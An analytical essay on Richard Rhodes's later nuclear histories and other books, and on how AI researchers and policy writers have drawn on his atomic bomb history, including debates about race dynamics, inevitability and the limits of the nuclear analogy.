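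*Dark Sun* spent two weeks on the trade bestseller list, according to Publishers Weekly's *Books by Richard Rhodes and Complete Book Reviews*. A jury of historians chose it as one of three finalists for the 1996 Pulitzer Prize in history, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* listing, but the prize went to Alan Taylor's *William Cooper's Town*, a study of the early American frontier. The nomination in history was new for Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had won for general nonfiction. Neil Sheehan later drew on *Dark Sun*, among other published work, for his history of the American missile programme, as The New York Review of Books noted.

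### Arsenals of Folly and the Reykjavik summit

The American stockpile grew from 298 bombs in 1950 to 27,100 weapons in 1962. In *Arsenals of Folly: The Making of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2007), Rhodes took the story to the end of the Cold War. The subtitle is misleading, because he gives most of his attention to how the race ended. The book opens with about twenty pages on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. In *Reviving the Great Man Theory*, a New York Sun critic found these pages captivating.

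Rhodes gave Walker several reasons why the two countries built so many weapons. Neither knew how many were enough. Soviet factories had to exceed their annual quotas for warheads, as for any other product. In the United States the air force chose the targets, which determined how many bombs and bombers it needed and so how much money it got. By the early 1950s it had 47 percent of the defence budget, and the navy and the army then decided they needed nuclear weapons too. Planners also counted only blast damage, although fire would destroy a much larger area, and this further inflated the number of weapons they required. These explanations fit the numbers better than any theory of deterrence, since China managed for decades with a small arsenal.

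The story centres on the October 1986 meeting between President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since the end of the Second World War. Gorbachev wanted to end the expense of the Cold War because his country could not feed itself. In Rhodes's telling, Reagan asked during a discussion of missiles in Europe why they did not simply get rid of all of them. He imagined the two men returning in ten years to destroy the last missile and open a bottle of champagne.

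The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield in space that would shoot down incoming warheads. Reagan distrusted treaties and wanted the shield as a guarantee. He liked to point out that nobody had thrown away their gas masks when countries banned poison gas. The Politburo had authorized Gorbachev to make a deal only if SDI stayed in the laboratory.

The SDI missile shield did not work, and Rhodes thinks it never would have. One version needed nuclear bombs in orbit to power X-ray lasers. No system could stop a thousand warheads, but if the two sides disarmed, even a poor one might stop the last five or ten, and the side that had it could then attack without fear of retaliation. The Soviets therefore saw SDI as more of a threat the closer the two sides came to eliminating their nuclear weapons.

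Reagan asked his advisers what to do. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told him to take the best offer the country had ever had. Richard Perle, a defence official who had spent years opposing arms treaties, warned that Congress would then cut off money for SDI. Reagan refused the deal, and he and Gorbachev both left angry.

Walker's claim that the world came "heartbreakingly close" to getting rid of nuclear weapons seems too strong. Gorbachev had won the Politburo's consent by assuring its members that his offer of abolition was only propaganda, so he might have had trouble at home if Reagan had accepted. Reagan would have needed the Senate's approval, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified at the idea of losing her country's weapons. Rhodes told the story from memory and placed the shooting down of a Korean airliner after the leaders' first meeting, though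 it happened in 1983, before Gorbachev took power. Rhodes's more modest conclusion, that Reykjavik was the beginning of the end of the Cold War, holds up better. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

By 2012 Rhodes had written a play about the summit. The material suits the stage because two leaders met for two days in one small house and aides held meetings in the bathtubs.

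Reviewers of *Arsenals of Folly* were divided. According to a digest of reviews in The Week, the historian Timothy Naftali found it uneven but at times captivating, while Gabriel Schoenfeld of *Commentary* accused Rhodes of trying to score partisan points. In *A Colder War*, The Nation's critic thought no other writer could have produced such a portrait of the nuclear age.

*The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), the last of the four volumes, covers the years after the Cold War, when the main worries were new nuclear states and terrorists. Publishers Weekly called it an "absorbing conclusion". Rhodes told Patel how the American diplomat Thomas Graham spent two years travelling from capital to capital to persuade governments to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, could have lapsed in 1995. Rhodes also interviewed Swedish scientists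 who had once worked on a bomb. They gave it up when the Soviets developed hydrogen bombs, because two would have been enough to destroy Sweden.

### Did nuclear weapons limit war?

Rhodes's case that the bomb ended world-scale war rests on his death counts of 15 million in 1943 and one to two million a year since 1945. The first figure is plausible, because common estimates of the dead in the Second World War run from 60 to 80 million, or about ten million a year, and 1943 was among the worst years. The second is too high for recent decades if it means people killed directly. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths from organized violence, recorded fewer than a million in every year from 1989 to 2024. Including deaths from famine and disease would raise the totals, but estimates of those are much less certain. Annual deaths did fall, probably by more than Rhodes thinks.

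Nuclear weapons may not have caused it. The 1943 figure includes the Holocaust, which stopped because the Allies destroyed the government carrying it out. Germany and Japan, which had started the war, lost it and were occupied, and American troops and alliances stayed in both regions. People who had lived through two world wars had good reason to avoid a third, even without the bomb. A long peace among great powers also had a precedent, since Europe had gone from 1815 to 1914 without a general war.

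The best evidence Rhodes offered Patel is that the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam rather than use its nuclear weapons, because nuclear powers backed its enemy. This supports the claim that fear of retaliation kept some wars from growing. The claim fits Korea less well, because the Soviet arsenal was tiny when the fighting began and China had no nuclear weapons. Deterrence probably helped keep the peace between Washington and Moscow, but the death counts cannot measure how much.

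Rhodes told Walker that deterrence is "not a very strong theory", even if nuclear weapons do deter at some basic level. He also thinks deterrence is changing for the worse. In 1999 Pakistan fought a border conflict with India, assuming that its nuclear arsenal would stop India from escalating. Rhodes thinks Russia has adopted the same approach in Ukraine, and he finds it terrifying.

He nevertheless wants to abolish the weapons, and reconciles the two positions with an idea he calls deterrence without weapons. He argues that if every country knows how to make a bomb and can see that nobody is making one, the knowledge alone should deter, because anyone who cheated would soon face rivals who had rebuilt their own arsenals. As a first step, each side could store its warheads ten miles from its missiles. An attack that now takes thirty minutes would then take about three hours, leaving time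 to talk.

Patel objected that a cheater might finish a bomb while everyone else was still negotiating. Rhodes conceded that the plan could not have worked in 1946 but thinks modern surveillance has made it possible. He was too confident about surveillance. He put the world's arsenals at 30,000 to 40,000 weapons, when the total in 2023 was about 12,500. He also said that international inspectors had accounted for all of them outside North Korea, but the International Atomic Energy Agency does not count the warheads of the nuclear powers.

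Rhodes traces his plan to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which Oppenheimer helped to write, and described it to Patel as a system of open inspection. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, the report concluded that inspection alone would fail and proposed that an international agency own all fissile material from the mine onward, a much larger demand on governments. Even if arsenals did keep the peace after 1945, that does not prove that the ability to build them would work as well.

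### The case for nuclear power

Rhodes opposes nuclear weapons but supports nuclear power. In *Nuclear Renewal: Common Sense about Energy* (1993) he argued that nuclear power was cheap, efficient and quite safe. France already got about three-quarters of its electricity from it. In *Audubon*, James Ridgeway called the book a "flippity tract" that "airily dismisses" Chernobyl and discounts widespread public opposition. The complaint about Chernobyl would be hard to make against *Arsenals of Folly*, which begins with the accident. *Scientific American* described Rhodes as well informed and his case for nuclear power as attractive.

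Rhodes has not changed his mind about nuclear waste, which he told Patel is "not a big problem except politically". His favourite evidence comes from Gabon, where natural reactors ran in a bed of uranium ore about two billion years ago and their waste never moved out of the ore. This shows that rock can hold such waste for a very long time, but engineers still have to find suitable rock. Rhodes's "except politically" also mentions only briefly the opposition that Ridgeway accused him of discounting.

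### Violence

After Rhodes published *A Hole in the World* (1990), a memoir of his childhood, so many other survivors of abuse wrote to him that he and his wife, Ginger, turned the letters into a book, *Trying to Get Some Dignity* (1996). Christopher Lehmann-Haupt of the *New York Times* praised the memoir's clear prose. The novelist Russell Banks thought Rhodes had given his father and stepmother almost no inner life, and wanted an explanation of why the father did nothing.

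Rhodes looked for a general explanation of violence in *Why They Kill* (1999), about the criminologist Lonnie Athens, who, like Rhodes, had survived an abusive childhood. Athens interviewed very violent criminals at length and concluded that people learn violence in stages, a process he calls violentization. They are first brutalized and subjugated by others, then coached to be violent, and finally they commit violence themselves. Athens reasons that an abused child who grows up peaceful missed at least one of these experiences.

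The theory would obviously appeal to someone with Rhodes's history, because it explains why he did not become violent. But interviews with criminals cannot show how many people went through the same experiences and harmed nobody. Rhodes also applied the theory to famous cases, including the boxer Mike Tyson and Lee Harvey Oswald, who killed President Kennedy. Paul Chance, in *Psychology Today*, thought the book failed when it reached these cases.

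*Masters of Death* (2002) examines how ordinary men became killers in the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot Jews in the German-occupied east. Hilary Earl wrote in the Jewish studies journal *Shofar* that Rhodes mostly summarized existing research but made it accessible in English for the first time. Lawrence Stokes, in the *Canadian Journal of History*, credited him with the first book-length narrative in English focused on that phase of the Holocaust.

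### Science, technology and other lives

In *Deadly Feasts* (1997) Rhodes traced a group of fatal brain diseases from a New Guinea people who ate their dead to the British epidemic of mad cow disease. He warned that the United States "still has a chance to avoid" an epidemic of its own, as Publishers Weekly put it. No such epidemic came, and the human form of the disease has killed a few hundred people worldwide. Rhodes had reason to worry in 1997, when nobody knew how many people were infected, but the book shows that he can explain a danger well without being able to judge its size.

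He then edited *Visions of Technology* (1999), an anthology of a century of debate about machines. *Energy: A Human History* (2018) covers about five centuries of energy sources, from wood to wind. His biographies include *John James Audubon* (2004), which was nominated for the *Los Angeles Times* book award, and *Hedy's Folly* (2011), about the film star and inventor Hedy Lamarr. *Hell and Good Company* (2015) is a history of the Spanish Civil War drawn from memoirs.

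*Making Love* (1992), a sexual memoir, was the failure among these later books. The novelist Martin Amis called it "a cataract of embarrassment". For *Farm* (1989), Rhodes reduced forty-two notebooks to 336 pages, and *Time* judged the result a "near perfect piece of reportage".

A 25th-anniversary edition of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* came out in 2012 with a new foreword, and a documentary based on *A Hole in the World* came out in 2026. Rhodes's most recent book is *Scientist* (2021), a biography of the biologist E. O. Wilson based partly on interviews with him. In 2023 Rhodes told Patel that he planned to write about Rabi next, and that the book might be called *Unintended Consequences*.

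## How did Rhodes come to be cited on AI, and what has he said about it?

### A "cult classic"

In the May 2023 podcast episode *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes, then 85, that his book had become "a cult classic in AI" and asked whether he knew. Rhodes said no. Patel explained that people working on AI had recommended the book to him because the story reminded them of their own field, and that they saw themselves as having reached about page 400 of it.

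That July, as the film *Oppenheimer* came out, Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that the book was "a kind of holy text" for some AI researchers. The same month, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that it was popular among employees of the AI company Anthropic. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, reading the book became popular "especially after Situational Awareness". In that 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would start a new Manhattan Project for AI.

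This evidence is thin, because Patel, the journalists and *Notes on Dark Sun* describe people encountered in person or through their writing, and none gives a count. The book's sales do not help, because it had been selling for decades before AI researchers became well known. The reports agree with one another and make it likely that the book has a following at some AI companies, but they cannot show how large that following is or whether reading the book has changed what anyone does.

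### What AI researchers see in it

Rhodes's history appeals to people in AI first because it shows a few people taking an early scientific hint seriously. Patel compared Szilard's idea of the chain reaction with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which adjusts a network of simple connected units to fit examples. He also pointed to scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI models improve as developers make them larger. He said that extending the curve by another factor of a hundred gives you something that looks like human-level intelligence.

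Patel cast Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as the Szilard of AI. He credited Sutskever with first training a neural network called ImageNet, but ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Sutskever helped build the network that won a contest based on it in 2012, and the win persuaded many researchers that deep learning worked. Like Szilard, he believed early that a modest result would lead to something enormous.

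Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, read the book on holiday that summer and wrote about it in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023). He thought the bomb and AI differed most in how predictable they were. The bomb was very hard to build but fairly easy to foresee. Physicists estimated with pen and paper how much uranium it needed, and before anyone had made plutonium, they roughly predicted that it would fission. In AI, Barak thought, people could predict near-term scores on particular tests fairly reliably, but not what those scores would mean for the world.

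Barak makes the physicists sound better at prediction than they were. Frisch and Peierls, for instance, greatly underestimated the uranium a bomb would need. But they knew what kind of thing they were predicting. AI researchers cannot learn that from a scaling law, which relates a model's size to its average error but does not show which abilities will appear as the error falls.

### Would someone have built it anyway?

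Barak also noticed how much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from haste. Whenever its leaders had several methods to choose from, they tried all of them at once, and the project cost almost 1 percent of a year's gross domestic product. Other countries later built bombs, or came close to having the ability, for much less. Barak concluded that the cost of any particular advance falls exponentially, so over time the advance goes from impossible to inevitable.

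Barak expects the same of AI. At present, developers who make a model larger also train it on proportionally more data, and each piece of data passes through the whole model. The number of operations therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as many. Barak thinks this is wasteful, because each piece of data adds only a small, roughly fixed amount of information, and he expects researchers to find a method that needs fewer operations. A pause in development would then make little difference in the long run. It might even lead several companies or countries to reach the same abilities at about the same time, as he thinks would have happened with the bomb if the Americans had not rushed.

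The history of nuclear weapons supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Bombs did become cheaper, but only nine countries have them. Rhodes told Walker that people commonly but wrongly assume that a country that knows how to build nuclear weapons will inevitably do so. Most countries that could have built them chose not to for political reasons. Japan has tons of plutonium, and one of its officials estimated that it could have a bomb in six months. South Korea stopped a weapons programme in the 1970s after Henry Kissinger threatened to withdraw American troops.

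Barak knows this, and counts the small number of nuclear states among the things nobody could have taken for granted in 1945. He ends by saying that technology may be inevitable but the way people use it is not. His own example suggests that building a technology isn't inevitable either, since most countries without nuclear weapons have chosen not to build them.

In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the law professor Roberto Tallarita asked why people at AI companies keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, when many of them think it might destroy civilization. He looked in Rhodes's book for the reasons physicists had given, and found them "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now. He concluded that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it.

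Tallarita's first reason is inevitability. He quotes Rhodes's line, from the foreword to the 25th-anniversary edition, that "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence". If a technology is coming anyway, Tallarita observes, there is no point in asking whether to build it. But Rhodes was writing about discovery in that foreword. He called fission "a new insight into how the world works", an energetic reaction that scientists had finally learned to coax out of matter. A government still had to decide to build the factories, and Rhodes's remarks to Walker show that most governments decided not to.

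Tallarita takes another reason, disbelief, from the chemist Frederick Soddy. In a 1904 lecture, Soddy said that whoever learned to release the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely to happen. Tallarita recognizes the same disbelief in himself, since he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life choices. Disbelief can explain why people who hear a warning carry on as before, but it explains much less about Los Alamos, where the scientists expected the bomb to work.

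*Notes on Dark Sun* recommends Rhodes's sequel as a closer match. By the late 1940s the new technology already existed and the Americans were scaling it up. They were racing a communist rival, secrets were leaking from the leading laboratory, and a shortage of computing power was holding up the work. The sequel also lets readers see how a proposal to stop was made and why it failed, since in 1949 the government's own advisers formally recommended against building the hydrogen bomb.

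### A race against nobody

The reason for building the bomb that sounds most like current arguments about AI is that an enemy will build it first. Tallarita quotes the 1940 memorandum in which Frisch and Peierls told the British government that a bomb was possible. They warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They still recommended building it because Germany might be developing one.

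James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, realized in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and began taking sleeping pills. He told an interviewer in 1969 that he had taken them every night since. By 1943 he headed the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, had already drawn a different lesson from that fear in a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?* Szilard and his colleagues believed they were racing Germany, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time to use it in the war. Belfield's other example was Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles until he learned in 1961 that it had only four. In both cases, the fear of losing a race drove people to build weapons faster than their opponents' progress required.

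Tallarita expects fear of an enemy to produce the same result again. Belfield treats that fear as a belief that people can and should check. Belfield's reading is more useful, though checking was difficult in 1942. Rhodes told Patel that the Allies could have learned about the German programme only from a human source, such as a spy, and that they had none. AI companies can learn a good deal by testing the products their rivals release, but an unreleased model is as hard to judge as a secret laboratory.

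### What Rhodes himself has said

Rhodes has said far less about AI than his readers have. He told Patel that it would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He said it was scaring a lot of people, while many others were refusing to face it. He thought governments should certainly regulate AI by law, as they had tried to do with nuclear weapons, with some success. "People have no idea what's coming, do they?" he added. He didn't explain why he thought AI would be so transformative, and Patel had just spent several minutes explaining how closely it resembled the bomb.

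His most developed idea about AI concerns unintended consequences. Rhodes said that every country that worked on the bomb imagined a weapon that would put it above all the others, like the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. Instead, the bomb limited national power, because nuclear states could no longer safely fight large wars against each other. He told Patel that he had been thinking about AI throughout their conversation, and that this was how AI fitted into the story of the bomb.

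The comparison is a useful warning to any government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance. However, although governments did not intend the bomb to limit their power, some of the scientists, Bohr above all, foresaw that it would.

Rhodes nevertheless doubts that scientists are the best people to forecast where their work will lead. When Patel asked why some physicists had predicted the bomb's progress so well, Rhodes replied that the physicists he knew had little interest in history or the future and cared about the present, "where the cutting edge is". His answer is a reason for AI researchers to hesitate before treating the book as a guide to their own field's future.

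Rhodes was more sarcastic in his interview with Walker, recorded shortly before *Oppenheimer* came out. He said that people always want to build a bureaucracy around a new invention, and that this was now happening with AI. In his telling, its developers had made their discoveries, turned them into money and gone to Washington to ask senators, "Please save us from ourselves." He imagined them adding that they must not be shut down, because they were getting rich. He may have been thinking of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked a Senate committee for regulation that May. Rhodes plainly distrusts the companies' motives, but this does not contradict what he told Patel, since a law can be sensible even if the people asking for it are self-interested.

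In an interview that Listening to America released in May 2024, Rhodes repeated the principle behind his advice to Patel, though AI did not come up. He said that new technologies have intended and unintended consequences, and that people bring them under control by surrounding them with "laws, and traditions, and structures". He thought the world was still a long way from doing this with nuclear weapons. He was writing his next book about a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who saved 90,000 babies, partly by teaching immigrant mothers how to care for them.

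### Why almost no one left Los Alamos

Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project had joined because they feared a German bomb. Patel asked Rhodes why they did not leave when they learned that the Germans were nowhere near one. Of Patel's questions, this one bears most directly on AI developers.

Rhodes answered that only Joseph Rotblat had done so. In his telling, Rotblat heard in May 1945 that Germany had been defeated, packed up and left, and General Groves threatened to have him jailed for fear he would talk. Rhodes was less sure of the story with Walker, recalling that Rotblat had seen that the work would not end with the war and had "kind of backed away".

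Rotblat gave a different account in his 1985 essay about leaving the project. He wrote that Chadwick told him late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He asked to go home at once, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had also been troubled since March, when he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Rotblat left while Germany was still fighting, as soon as he knew that it would not have a bomb. Rhodes is wrong to say that he left because the war in Europe was over. Rotblat knew before most of his colleagues because the head of the British mission told him. The authorities made him promise not to discuss his reasons, and he told people that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His departure therefore could not set an example, and the others cannot be blamed for staying that winter if they had not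 heard that Germany would not have a bomb.

By May 1945 they had no such excuse, since everyone knew that Germany was beaten. The reasons they gave for staying, such as curiosity and the wish to end the war with Japan, had little to do with a German bomb. Their circumstances also made it easy to carry on. Rhodes told Patel that the average age at Los Alamos was 27 and that many of the staff had come straight from graduate school. Most of them went back to their universities only when the war ended.

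Most workers elsewhere in the project could not have made Rotblat's choice, because Groves told people only what they needed to know for their jobs. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, women kept the needles on dials in the right place without knowing what they were making.

AI developers know what they are making, work in peacetime, can discuss their doubts in public and can change employers. These differences make it easier for them to leave, and harder to excuse those who stay despite serious doubts. But AI developers may never get news as clear as the German surrender. A company that justifies its work by pointing to a less careful competitor can nearly always find one. The scientists at Los Alamos had a good reason to start, and by the time it disappeared they had found others. Their case cannot predict what AI developers will do, but it suggests that they should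 decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

### Is AI really like the bomb?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued that comparisons with them are steering AI policy off course. She was writing about officials and policy analysts, not about Rhodes. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

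One of Gibbons's objections concerns who controls the technology. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and it could kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision alone, by releasing a model, but any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She cites two experts who argue that releasing such a powerful tool to the public has no nuclear equivalent.

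The closest nuclear parallel to releasing an AI model may be the open publication of the discovery of fission in 1939, from which physicists everywhere learned that a bomb might be possible. But building one still took uranium, factories and several years, whereas a released AI model works at once. Gibbons is right about this difference, and it weakens any plan to control AI by copying the treaties that control nuclear material, because inspectors can look for uranium mines and enrichment plants, but software is much easier to copy and hide.

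Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. The same reasoning could apply to releasing an AI model.

Barak had raised a different objection three years earlier. He argued that a more powerful bomb is simply more dangerous because a bomb can only destroy, whereas AI has many uses and a more capable system is sometimes safer, as with self-driving cars. Hackers can use AI to find flaws in software, but the software's makers can use it to fix them first, including in obscure code that nobody has had time to check. Barak did not claim to know which side would gain more. In responding to Rhodes's book, he accepted its history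 and questioned only what it implied for AI.

As Barak acknowledged, nuclear fission also has peaceful uses. That makes fission a better comparison for AI than the bomb, and Rhodes, who supports nuclear power, would presumably agree. But AI has many more uses than fission, and people have more reason to want it.

The best reply to these critics is that the history can be useful even though, as Gibbons and Barak have shown, AI does not behave like a bomb. Scientists in both fields have had to decide whether to start dangerous work, whom to tell about it and when to stop, so Rhodes's readers can learn from how the people who built the bomb handled those decisions.

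Writers disagree about what they should learn. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece about the history of the Manhattan Project, concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with Tallarita's view that the outcome is close to inevitable. Rhodes's books suggest that scientists' influence depends on when they act. In 1939 and 1940 a few refugees with no official position helped start the American and British programmes with a letter and a memorandum. By the time the government's advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, Truman had already put money for it in the budget.
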